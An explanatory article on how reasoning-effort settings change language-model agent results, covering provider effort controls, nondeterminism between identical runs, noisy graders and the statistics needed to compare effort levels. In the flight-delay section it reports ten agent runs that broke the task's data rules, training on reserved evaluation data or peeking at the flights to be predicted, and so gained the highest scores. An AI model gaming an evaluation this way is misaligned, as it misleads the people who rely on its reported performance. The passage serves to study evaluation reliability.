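# Measuring how reasoning effort changes the performance of language-model agents, and why reliable answers are expensive

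## What an effort setting is and what it means to measure its effect

Large language models produce text in tokens, each a short word or a piece of one. Most leading models are now reasoning models, a type that OpenAI's o1 made popular in 2024. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, a reasoning model writes out a trace that works through a problem step by step before it gives its answer. Longer traces cost more and take more time, but they often help on hard problems. Developers therefore offer a setting for how much computation to use on a request, usually with named effort levels such as low, medium, high and max. Changing the effort level does not change the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training.

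It takes an experiment to find out whether a higher effort level makes a model better at a job, and the experiment is hardest for agents, systems that carry out long tasks on a computer largely by themselves.

### One task from start to grade

Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks that an AI system must complete by typing commands into a computer terminal. One of them, sanitize-git-repo, asks the system to remove access keys and similar secrets from a software project without damaging the rest of it. The project is stored in git, a tool programmers use to record changes to their files.

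A language model on its own only generates text. To work on the project, it needs a harness, which is software that gives it tools, returns the output of each command to it, manages how much of the history stays in its context, and determines when the work stops. An agent is a language model that uses such tools to work on a task over many steps. A run is one complete attempt by an agent at one task. After the run, a grader (here a set of automatic tests) checks the result and records a pass or a fail.

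Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, gave this task to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, at several effort levels. A lower-effort run passed. The run at maximum effort spent more of its steps checking its own work, but it failed because it rewrote the project's recorded history, which deleted a commit (one saved change) that the grader required. An agent that repeats a task at the same effort level often passes once and fails the next time, so these two runs can't establish that maximum effort is bad for GLM-5.2 on this task.

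A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with their graders, and a benchmark pass is one run on every task. The pass rate, which papers often call pass@1, is the share of runs that succeed. In the same study, GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, solved 76 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks at high effort, a pass rate of 85.4%. Some papers instead report pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any one of k attempts succeeds. For the same agent, pass@k is always at least as high as pass@1, so the two aren't comparable.

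### What the setting controls

OpenAI lists seven possible effort values (none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh and max), though a model need not support all of them. Anthropic's developer guide, *Effort*, lists five, from low to max. Google's Gemini 2.5 took a number of thinking tokens instead, according to Docker's comparison of providers' controls, *Thinking / Reasoning*. Newer Gemini models take a named thinking level, as Wei et al. (2026) note in *Exstill*.

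A named effort level influences how much a model tends to reason but doesn't fix the amount. Anthropic's guide calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude skips thinking on simple tasks at low effort, almost always thinks at high, and has no constraint on the depth of its thinking at max. OpenAI's models also adapt within a level, using fewer tokens on simple tasks. Wei et al. report that raising the effort of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese open-weight model, from 25 to 100 on its numerical scale multiplied output tokens by about 2.5 across eight reasoning benchmarks.

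A separate parameter sets a hard limit on total output. OpenAI warns that a response can reach this limit before any visible text appears, in which case the customer pays for reasoning and receives no answer. Results for a high effort level under a tight limit therefore partly reflect the limit.

### How models learn to follow it

Published recipes differ widely. The simplest is to have the model imitate examples. *K2-V2* (2025) describes an open model fine-tuned on example answers at three levels of effort, each with its own marker at the start of the reasoning block. The marker used at answer time then sets the level. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models learned to follow effort keywords in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's request.

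Other developers put a price on length. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), gives the most detail. A line at the start of the system prompt states an effort number b between 1 and 100. The model then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it makes many attempts at each problem and training strengthens the kinds of attempt that score well. It makes several attempts at each of several effort numbers, and every attempt loses some of its score for length:

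penalty = min( C, k(b) × ℓ / L ), where k(b) = k₀ × exp( −(b − b_min) / τ )

Here ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens, L is a reference length and C is the largest deduction allowed. The coefficient k(b) sets how heavily length is penalized. It starts at k₀ for the lowest effort number used in training, b_min, and falls exponentially as b rises, dropping to about 37% of its value with each increase of τ in b. If τ were 25, for example, a reasoning token at b = 100 would carry about a seventh of the penalty it carries at b = 50. Training compares each attempt only with other attempts at the same problem and the same b, so a long high-effort answer is never compared directly with a short low-effort one.

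Thinking Machines similarly trained its open-weight model Inkling by varying the system message and the penalty per token together, so that the model learned to associate each stated effort with a penalty. *e1* (2025) also trained models to follow an effort value in the prompt, and found that, at the same value, they used more tokens on harder competition problems than on easier ones.

A third approach uses token budgets. According to Sun and colleagues, the Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K3 with a penalty for exceeding a token budget set for each problem, and in agentic tasks the budget also covers the text of tool calls. In the L1 method, the user states the budget. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) describes two versions, one that aims for an exact number of tokens and one that treats the number as a maximum. For Alibaba's Qwen3, an external limit interrupts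 the reasoning when the budget runs out.

None of these recipes rewards a higher level for succeeding where a lower one failed. Sun and colleagues point out that this kind of training does not guarantee that a higher setting will do at least as well on any individual task. More thinking usually comes with better average results, but researchers need to measure this for each model.

### The same word at different providers

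With such different training, there is little reason to expect "high" to mean the same amount of work everywhere, and some of the differences are cruder than that. DeepSeek's public service offers three levels, and the one called low corresponds to 50 on the scale of 100. High is 75 and max is 100. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents for data work in large companies, recorded what several models do with a level they don't separately offer:

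| Model | Request: low | Request: medium | Request: high | Request: extra-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | low | medium | high | extra-high |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen 3.8 Max | low | medium | high | high |
| Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | low | high | high | maximum |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | high | high | high | maximum |

A tester who ran GLM 5.3 Flash at low, medium and high effort would be running the same setting three times, so any differences in the results would be noise.

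When a request omits the effort setting, the model uses a default level, which differs between models. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) found that the reported level was medium for GPT-5.6 models, while the documented level was high for the Claude models that have the setting. The cloud host Tinfoil lists max as the default for Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3. A comparison of these models "at default settings" would therefore mix three effort levels.

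The default effort level can also change between versions of a product. Anthropic lowered the default from high in Claude Opus 5 to medium in Claude Opus 5.5, so software that doesn't set an effort level dropped to medium when its owner upgraded. The company also recalibrated the levels of Claude Sonnet 5.5 and advises customers to run a new effort sweep, which tests the same model on the same tasks at several levels. The levels have a clear order within one model, but their names are close to useless for comparing computation across models, where tokens or dollars are better measures.

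### What changes inside an agent

In a single question and answer, effort mostly changes the length of the reasoning. In an agent, it also affects what the agent decides to do next. According to Anthropic, Claude at lower effort levels tends to combine several operations into fewer tool calls and act without explaining its plan first. At higher levels, it may make more calls and explain its plan before acting.

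Raising the effort setting can nearly double the number of times an agent calls the model. Sun and colleagues looked at the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a software-engineering benchmark, that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort level. The agent averaged 14.7 calls per task at low effort and 28.4 at xhigh. Each call sends the accumulated history to the model again, so the charge for input alone rose from $0.17 to $0.60 per task. Switching reasoning off can also lengthen a run. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in that family, averaged 21.5 calls at none and 5.4 at low on tasks it solved at every level, and the runs without reasoning cost 4.58 times as much. A higher effort setting therefore doesn't always mean that an agent uses more computation in total.

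Some products change more than the effort level at their highest settings. GPT-5.6 has an option called Ultra, which in Raschka's account uses roughly the same effort as max but splits the work among four subagents, additional copies that run in parallel. If Ultra beats high, the improvement may come from the deeper reasoning or from the extra agents, and comparing only those two settings can't separate the effects. OpenAI also sells a "pro" mode that does more work per answer and can be combined with any effort level.

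### Three questions about a higher level

People who ask whether higher effort "works" may mean any of three questions, and the answers can differ. We write p(i, e) for the probability that a run on task i succeeds at effort level e.

The first question is whether the average pass rate, p(i, e) averaged over all the tasks, is larger at the higher effort level. A benchmark score estimates this average.

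The second question is whether the agent becomes more likely to solve a particular task. Suppose a benchmark had two tasks, and higher effort moved the success rate on the first from 20% to 70% and on the second from 90% to 60%. The average would rise from 55% to 65%, but a user who only cares about the second task would be worse off. When Sun and colleagues moved GPT-5.6 Sol from high to xhigh on Terminal-Bench, it solved five tasks it had failed before and failed eight it had solved. They call the losses "regressions" but note that these are observed reversals, which chance can produce even when no task's probability of success has fallen. With one run per task at each level, we can't tell for which of the thirteen tasks that probability changed. Answering the second question takes repeated runs of the same task, which is much more work than answering the first.

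The third question is whether the gain is worth its price. Say a higher level lifts the pass rate from 70% to 74% and the average cost of a run from $1 to $3. Each additional success then costs $2 / 0.04, or $50. That may be worth paying to fix a bug that would take an engineer all afternoon, but far too much for sorting emails. Another model may also offer a better deal. *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026), by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, found that for every effort level of the mid-sized GPT-5.6 Terra, some level of the smaller Luna or the larger Sol scored higher at no extra cost or matched it for less. So even when more effort on Terra is worth the extra money, switching models might be a better use of it.

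Cost needs to be measured as carefully as accuracy. Moon sent each of 30 competition-mathematics problems to Claude Sonnet 5 ten times, five with effort set to high and five with the setting left out. The requests that set effort cost about one cent more per call, and the 95% interval for that difference excluded zero. The accuracy difference was 1.3 percentage points, with an interval from −2.7 to +4.7. But high is the model's default, and Anthropic states that the two requests produce exactly the same behaviour, so chance or the order of the calls (the one that set effort always went first) seems a likelier cause of the price gap than effort.

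### Who needs the answers

Users need to choose a default, mostly by answering the second and third questions for their own work. Raschka counted 72 configurations of GPT-5.6 across model, effort, product and speed. Experience doesn't help much with the choice, because a successful run at max doesn't show whether low would have been enough. Sun and colleagues compare effort to what economists call a credence good, a service, such as some car repairs, that the buyer can't be sure was needed even afterwards. OpenAI leaves the measurement to customers, recommending xhigh only when their own evaluations show a clear benefit, and Anthropic gives similar advice for its top levels.

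Developers and independent testers mainly want an answer to the first question that lets them compare models. Thinking Machines published Inkling's results at effort 0.99 beside Gemini 3.1 Pro at high, Claude Fable 5 at max and GPT-5.6 Sol at "max/xhigh". A table like that is a reasonable way to compare models at strong settings, but it doesn't show which model does best for the same money.

Safety evaluators instead need to know what a model can do at its strongest, including things its developer would prefer it couldn't do. A test at the default level could miss an ability that a determined user would reach by turning the effort up. Anthropic recommends max for measuring the most a model can do, and Thinking Machines ran its benchmarks at an effort of 0.99, including the tests of whether Inkling refuses harmful requests. But the highest effort setting may not produce the best performance.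 In *Argo-Bench*, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 26.9 at medium and 26.2 at high. A gap that small could easily be chance, so an evaluator who needs to find the model's best performance has to test more than the top level and run each level more than once.

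## Why identical runs give different results

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token it could write next, and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. Raising a parameter called temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance, and at temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token. The model computes the next set of probabilities from the text so far, including the new token, so once two runs have picked different tokens, the model is working from different text in each.

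A different token may change only the wording of a short answer, but it can lead an agent to run a different command and then plan its next step from different output.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) gives an example from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The task was to let programmers loop over the pages of a long list in the usual Python way. In two runs, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" in one and "Let me check the Django source code" in the other. In the first run, it then searched a single file whose location it had assumed, while in the second it searched the whole directory. It found the right file both times, but in the first run it inserted its new code in a place that broke the program, and only the second run passed. The two runs also differed in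 many later places, so the wording at token 94 may not have decided the outcome.

Runs usually diverge much earlier than that. For DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B fine-tuned for programming, the median first difference came at the fifth token. Many of these differences are harmless. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that agents tend to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Other differences affect the work itself. In *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), which asks agents to diagnose bugs in software that runs across several machines, some repeated attempts at the same bug started by reading different parts of the code. When the evidence for a bug is weak, where an agent starts reading can determine which explanation it later defends.

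### Why temperature 0 doesn't fix it

Identical requests often get different answers even at temperature 0, which removes the random pick. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that sending a large Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

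The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a sum. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 up to 1,010.

A model's probabilities depend on a great many such additions. A server handles customers' requests in batches, and the fastest order of addition depends on the batch's size. The number of other people using the service at that moment can therefore change the last digits of a probability. This rarely matters unless two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% on one computer set-up, while "have"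 led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64% on another.

Researchers ran small models at temperature 0 on twelve combinations of graphics chip, chip count and batch size. With the common 16-bit number format BF16, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters gave diverging answers to over 90% of the problems in a mathematics benchmark. With 32-bit numbers, the share fell to 2.2%. On a 30-problem competition set, the 16-bit accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the twelve set-ups, equivalent to fewer than three problems.

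Engineers can remove this source of variation, but the model runs more slowly. When Thinking Machines Lab fixed the order of addition regardless of batch size, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical, but a separate speed test took 42 seconds instead of 26. Answers are also guaranteed to match only on the same type of chip. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) tries to remove this limitation with stricter arithmetic. Someone who rents a model from a provider has to accept whatever arithmetic the provider uses.

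Even perfect repeatability would help little in comparing effort levels. A low-effort run would repeat exactly, but it would still be only one of the many paths the agent could have taken. And for models such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the effort level is a line in the prompt. Changing it changes the text from the start, so the low-effort and high-effort runs would still diverge, partly because of effort and partly for reasons as arbitrary as the wording in the Django example.

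### How far a benchmark score moves

Bjarnason and colleagues measured what this does to scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems graded by automatic tests. They tested three open-weight models, Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Mistral's larger Devstral-2. They tried each model in two harnesses, nano-agent and R2E-Gym, and at two temperatures, 0 and the one its developer suggests, for a total of twelve configurations. They ran the full benchmark ten times with each configuration, which took 60,000 runs and 1.88 million tool calls.

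The table gives the average pass rate across the ten passes and the standard deviation, which measures how far a single pass's rate typically is from that average.

| Model | Harness | Suggested temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
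| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

The gap between the best and worst of ten identical runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym, for instance, scored between 21.4% and 26.4% at its suggested temperature. A team that ran it once before a change and once after could have reported a 5-point improvement from a change that had no effect.

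Temperature 0 didn't reduce the standard deviation in any of the six rows, and in four it was higher. Ten passes give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the increases may be chance, but there is no sign of the stability people expect from this setting. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the first difference came later, at a median of token 56 instead of token 5, but that is still very early in an agent's run, and everything after it can differ. Temperature 0 also cut that model's pass rate by 11 points in one harness and 15 in the other, so a tester who chose it for stability would have measured a much worse agent.

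The median standard deviation of an agent's score across passes was 1.5 points in this study. At that level, the difference between two single passes has a standard deviation of √2 × 1.5, or about 2.1 points, so two passes of the same agent would differ by more than 2.1 points about a third of the time. Reliably detecting a true gain of 2 points takes about nine passes of each agent, according to the paper's power calculation.

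It may seem odd that 500 tasks don't average the noise away. If an agent solves task i with probability pᵢ, and the results on different tasks are independent, the variance of the score from one pass over N tasks is

variance = (1/N²) × Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

A task adds nothing to this sum if the agent always solves it or always fails it, and adds the most, 0.25, if the odds are even. Suppose an agent has even odds on 200 of 500 tasks and never varies on the other 300. The standard deviation is then √(200 × 0.25) / 500, or 1.4 percentage points, about what the study found. *AgentLens* (2026) shows the same pattern in a smaller coding benchmark. Over five runs of the open-weight model GLM-5.1, 15 of 32 scenarios passed every time, one failed every time, and the other 16 passed in some runs and failed in others.

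Whereas pass@k needs only one success in k attempts, a stricter measure, pass^k, needs all k to succeed. The gap between the two shows how much of an agent's success depends on luck. If an agent ran a task m times and succeeded c times, the task's contribution to each is:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A task that an agent solved in six of ten runs counts as 0.6 towards pass@1, 1 towards pass@5, and 0.02 towards pass^5.

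DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%. Given five attempts at each task, it would solve 52.9% of the tasks at least once but only 15.5% all five times, leaving about 37% with a mixture of passes and failures. Devstral-2 in nano-agent was more consistent and would solve 76.2% at least once and 49.1% every time. The at-least-once rate matters to a user who can easily check the results and keep a good one, while the every-time rate matters to someone who needs the agent to work unattended every night.

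### One job, 52 times

Most people who use an agent care more about their own tasks than about 500 others. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) studies a single machine-learning job in depth. The agent receives working code that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. It may edit the code and run 40 experiments to improve the predictions. The researchers then score the finished program on a million flights the agent never saw. The score, called AUC, is the chance that the program rates a random late flight as more likely to be late than a random on-time one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the starting code scores 0.7148.

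One experiment paired three harnesses (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with two open-weight models (GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash) and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. The main results exclude ten of the 312 runs, which broke the task's rules about data. Across the remaining runs, the pairings' average scores ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456, a spread of 0.0095. The median pairing had a standard deviation of 0.0107 across its runs, so chance variation between runs affected a single score more than the choice of harness and model did.

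Nearly all the variation between identical runs came from differences in the programs the agents wrote, rather than from the grading. When the researchers retrained a delivered program from scratch, its score changed by no more than about 0.0002 in the cases they checked.

Comparing averages over three runs often puts the wrong pairing ahead. The researchers tried every possible draw of three runs from each of two pairings that shared a model. The pairing with the lower average over all its runs came out ahead in 28 to 44% of the draws, where a coin toss would give 50%. They estimate that separating the best harness from the worst would take about 39 runs of each on GLM-5.3, a larger model they tested later, and about 113 on GLM-5.3 Flash. A test designed in advance might need more, because they picked the best and worst harnesses after seeing the data, which tends to exaggerate the gap between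 them.

Moving from GLM-5.3 Flash to GLM-5.3 was a bigger change, and 52 runs per harness were enough to detect it. The average score rose by 0.0091 (95% interval 0.0066 to 0.0115), while the cost at list prices rose about fifteenfold. With only one run of each model, the smaller Flash model would still have scored higher 28% of the time. Moving between neighbouring effort levels doesn't change the model, so the effect is probably no easier to detect.

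None of the runs set an effort level, so both GLM models ran at their default, which was the highest. Their results still varied between identical runs, but we don't know whether they would have varied more at a lower level.

The ten rule-breaking runs show that results can vary by more than small fluctuations around an average. Some of these runs trained on data that the rules reserved for evaluation, and others used information from the batch of flights they were supposed to predict. They produced the seven highest scores in the study, up to 0.8293, while the best run that followed the rules scored 0.7695. An agent that occasionally breaks the rules could make an effort level look much better than it is, especially if the tester reports the best run.

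Identical runs also varied in cost. Three runs with the Hermes harness on one model cost $0.24, $0.47 and $1.09. In an earlier part of the study, 25 pairings of harness and model had complete cost records for three runs, and the most expensive run cost a median of 2.2 times as much as the least expensive. One run at each of two effort levels is therefore a poor guide to how much more the higher level costs.

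These results come from one task, and the numbers would be different for another. When the researchers scored the same programs on flights from a later year, the standard deviation fell to 0.0060, but the spread between pairings fell further, to 0.0021.

### When the grader varies

The graders discussed so far have been automatic tests or a fixed calculation. Many benchmarks instead use a language model as the grader, and it can give the same work different grades for all the reasons above.

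Senior SWE-Bench, a software-engineering benchmark, counts how many of an agent's solutions are "tasteful". Among other criteria, a tasteful solution must score well enough on a rubric and be less than twice as long as a reference solution. For *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7*, Dan Luu had a coding agent regrade the finished solutions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 ten times with the benchmark's own grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The new verdict differed from the published one 23% of the time, and the typical verdict across the ten regradings differed from it in 21% of cases. The solutions did not change, so the grader caused all of these differences.

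Most of the flipped verdicts came from one criterion, "relative taste", which flipped in 32% of cases, compared with 3% for the task rubric. This was an informal exercise on one benchmark, but the gap suggests that a grader's noise depends heavily on the criterion. When Luu tried GPT-5.6 Sol as the grader, the number of solutions judged tasteful fell by more than half for both models. This difference between graders is systematic, so averaging more verdicts from either one wouldn't remove it.

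Pass/fail cut-offs make small differences count for more. On one task the reference solution had 61 lines, and GLM-5.2 passed with 121 lines but would have failed with 122. If an agent's solutions to this task usually had between 110 and 134 lines, a gradual scale would give them all nearly the same mark, but a cut-off at 122 would give about half of them full credit and the rest none. Changing the effort level would probably make answers slightly longer, which could then look like a large change in ability.

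Some cut-offs are unavoidable, since software either does what its user needs or doesn't. Cut-offs are harder to defend for qualities that vary by degree, such as length or style, where a benchmark could also report the underlying score.

Inconsistent verdicts on individual runs don't always change the total much, because reversals in opposite directions cancel. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark of agents that work with images and tools, had its model-based grader judge the same finished runs three times. The overall success rate had a standard deviation of 0.95 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.79 for Kimi 2.6. When the agent's runs were repeated as well, the standard deviations were 1.21 and 0.70. The grader was a substantial part of the noise, but the noise was small. In *AgentLens*, whether the agent reached a formally verified result accounted for 60.5% of the variance in the overall index,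 and the judge's scores mattered less.

### Do stronger models vary less?

The two largest studies used open-weight models. Those in the SWE-bench study are far behind today's best, and those in the flight-delay study are recent but not at the frontier. There is less evidence on the strongest commercial models, but some of it is encouraging. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), agents extracted specifications from electronics datasheets to check 25 claims. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 passed all 25 in each of three repeats, whereas the smaller Qwen3.6-27B passed 23, then 19, then 15.

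The models differ less clearly on a harder judgement. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) gave agents simulated financial data and asked for a yes-or-no conclusion about whether returns were predictable. Among the commercial models, two runs on identical data disagreed 12% of the time for Anthropic's Opus, 15% for OpenAI's Sol and 20% for its Terra. Qwen3-32B was much less consistent. Its results, converted in the same way, imply disagreement about 47% of the time, close to the 50% expected from coin tosses.

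*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* found that outcome consistency was low in all the models it tested. It also found that the frontier models of early 2026 showed no dependable improvement and that reliability lagged behind accuracy.

The variance formula largely reconciles these results. As a model improves, it goes from sometimes solving certain tasks to always solving them, and those tasks then add no noise. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra at low effort five times on 50 desktop-computer tasks, and it scored 90.8 ± 1.8%. If it had the same 90.8% chance of success on every task, the standard deviation would have been about 4 points. The smaller figure suggests that the model solves most of these tasks reliably and that a few account for most of the variation.

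Strong models' results vary again, though, when the work is harder. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 repeat several research problems. Gains from routine engineering recurred across runs, but gains that depended on a scientific insight were less stable. In *GameAnything* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 built games from the same 40 briefs more than once, and its scores on the same brief had a standard deviation of 7.6 points on average. It ranked second among the agents each time, but its lead over DeepSeek V4.1 Flash varied considerably.

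Results also depend on the harness. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of SWE-bench Verified in one harness and 34.9% in the other. In the weaker harness at temperature 0, allowing five attempts instead of one raised its score by 24.9 points, the largest such gain in the study. The model could evidently solve many of those tasks, but not reliably.

Tasks that an agent always solves or always fails, at every effort level, can't show whether more effort helps. The remaining tasks are often borderline ones, on which identical runs also disagree most. Sun and colleagues saw 13 reversals between high and xhigh, which is 15% of the Terminal-Bench tasks. Two identical runs of Sol disagreed at the same rate in the financial study, though the tasks are too different for the match to mean much.

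## How many tasks and runs a comparison needs

To tell a real effect of reasoning effort from chance variation, a tester can run each task more times or use more tasks. These reduce different errors, so doing more of one doesn't make up for too little of the other.

### The error in a measured difference

In a paired comparison of low and high effort, an agent runs each of n tasks K times at each setting. For each task, the tester subtracts the low-effort pass rate from the high-effort pass rate, then averages the n differences.

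With p(i, e) again standing for the probability that a run on task i succeeds at effort level e, the true effect on task i is

d(i) = p(i, high) − p(i, low)

Chance variation between runs is one reason the measured average can differ from the true one. A single run has variance p(1 − p), and the average of K runs has variance p(1 − p)/K. The variance of the difference between two averages is the sum of their variances. If w is the average of p(1 − p) over all tasks and both effort levels, a task's measured difference has an average variance of 2w/K.

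The measured effect of effort also depends on which tasks the benchmark includes. In the earlier two-task example, more effort raised the success rate by 50 points on one task and lowered it by 30 points on the other, so a benchmark with more tasks like the first would make high effort look better. The uncertainty from having only some of the possible tasks is called task-sampling variance. V is the variance of d(i) across all the tasks the benchmark might have included. It is zero if effort helps every task equally, and large if effort helps some tasks a lot and harms others.

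Averaging over n tasks divides both variances by n:

SE² = (V + 2w/K) / n

The standard error (SE) is the standard deviation of the measured difference across repetitions of the whole experiment, each with new tasks and new runs. The measured difference falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true difference about 95% of the time, so a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the measured difference. If the interval excludes zero, the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level.

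*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) brought this method to language models from the statistics of experiments in other fields. The central assumption is that a benchmark's questions are drawn at random from a much larger collection that nobody has written down.

Testers can calculate SE without knowing V and w separately, by dividing the standard deviation of the n measured differences by √n. To plan the next experiment, they need both numbers, and separating them takes at least two runs per task at each level. Run-to-run noise makes the measured differences vary more than the true effects do, so testers have to subtract 2w/K from the variance of the measured differences to get V. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, tested an estimate that left out this subtraction. With five answers per question, its typical error was about 70%, even with 2,000 questions.

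### What reruns can't fix

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when it exists. Researchers usually plan for 80% power and accept a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none. To meet both standards, the true difference has to be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors.

To halve the detectable difference, a tester has to halve SE, which means cutting SE² to a quarter. At the same K, that takes four times as many tasks and runs. Detecting a 1-point gain therefore takes 16 times as many runs as detecting a 4-point gain.

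Rerunning the same tasks is less effective because K divides only the 2w term, so V/n remains however large K becomes. The table shows the smallest detectable difference for a benchmark of 100 tasks with w = 0.10 and V = 0.02. The values are illustrative, but w is close to the 0.11 implied by the SWE-bench Verified results in the last section. A V of 0.02 means that the effect of more effort has a standard deviation of about 14 points across tasks.

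| Runs per task at each level | Runs in total | Detectable difference on these exact tasks | Detectable difference on tasks of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 12.5 points | 13.1 points |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5.6 points | 6.9 points |
| 10 | 2,000 | 4.0 points | 5.6 points |
| 100 | 20,000 | 1.3 points | 4.2 points |
| no limit | no limit | 0 | 4.0 points |

The last two columns apply to different claims. A company whose agent does the same 100 jobs every night only needs to know whether high effort helps on those jobs. The tasks aren't a sample from a larger set, so V drops out of the formula, and enough reruns can detect any difference. Wang's example is a driving test with a published list of questions, where a candidate only has to know the listed answers. Most people who read a benchmark score want to know how the agent will do on other tasks of the same kind. For them V stays in the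 formula, and no number of reruns on these 100 tasks could reliably detect a 3-point gain.

We can also write the formula as SE² = V/n + 2w/(nK). The first term depends only on the number of tasks, and the second only on the total number of runs. With 1,000 runs to spend, a tester could run 100 tasks five times at each level and detect a difference of 6.9 points, or run 500 tasks once at each level and detect a difference of 5.9 points. For a claim about tasks of this kind, adding new tasks is always at least as good as rerunning old ones, provided the new tasks are equally well made. But benchmarks have a fixed size and good tasks are expensive to write, so testers often have little choice but to rerun the ones they have.

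The uncertainty in a pass rate depends on whether the claim covers only the tasks tested or all tasks of that kind. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports data on a small coding agent that attempted 128 tasks eight times each, in two sessions of 512 runs. The agent never solved 83 of the tasks, always solved 10, and solved the other 35 only some of the time. For one session's pass rate on those exact tasks, the estimated standard deviation is 1.01 points, because only 34% of the variance is within tasks. Most of the rest comes from differences between tasks, and with 128 tasks the standard error for the broader claim is about 3.0 points. A formula that treats all 512 runs as independent gives 1.75 points, which is too large for the narrower claim and too small for the broader one.

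The flight-delay study by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka is an extreme case because it used only one task. It therefore can't estimate V, and even 52 runs per pairing can't show how the same agents would rank on a different task.

### Why the comparison should be paired

Some tasks are hard at every effort level. When a tester runs two levels on the same tasks, subtracting the results task by task removes this shared difficulty from the comparison. If the tester compares only the overall pass rates, the margin of error has to include the chance that one level got easier tasks, even though that couldn't have happened.

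Suppose the benchmark in the table has an average pass rate of about 50%. The total variance of a single result is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, of which w accounts for 0.10 and differences in difficulty between tasks account for the other 0.15. An unpaired analysis includes that 0.15 once for each effort level, so 0.30 replaces the V of 0.02. With five runs per task, analyzing the same runs without pairing raises the standard error from 2.4 points to 5.8 and the smallest detectable difference from 6.9 points to 16.3.

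Wang gives a similar calculation for HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems. With one answer per problem, two models need to differ by about 12 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired test. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and averaging many answers per problem as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. But pairing requires the result for every task, so readers can't do a paired analysis if a provider publishes only one total per effort level.

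### Tasks that come in groups

The formula assumes that tasks are independent, but benchmark tasks often share a source. A reading test may ask 16 questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will get many of them wrong. Miller recommends clustered standard errors for such benchmarks, which add a term for every pair of questions in the same group. This increases the standard error if questions in a group tend to be answered right or wrong together. For DROP, a reading benchmark, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. For MGSM, which has the same mathematics questions in several languages, it was 1.88 times the ordinary one, and for the reading test RACE-H only 1.10 times.

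Repeated runs of the same task also form a group. If a tester ran 89 tasks five times each and treated the results as 445 independent observations, the standard error would be too small for any claim about other tasks. Averaging each task's runs before calculating the standard error avoids this.

A standard approximation from survey statistics gives the size of the problem. If every group has m tasks, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group, the variance grows by a factor of

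1 + (m − 1) × ρ

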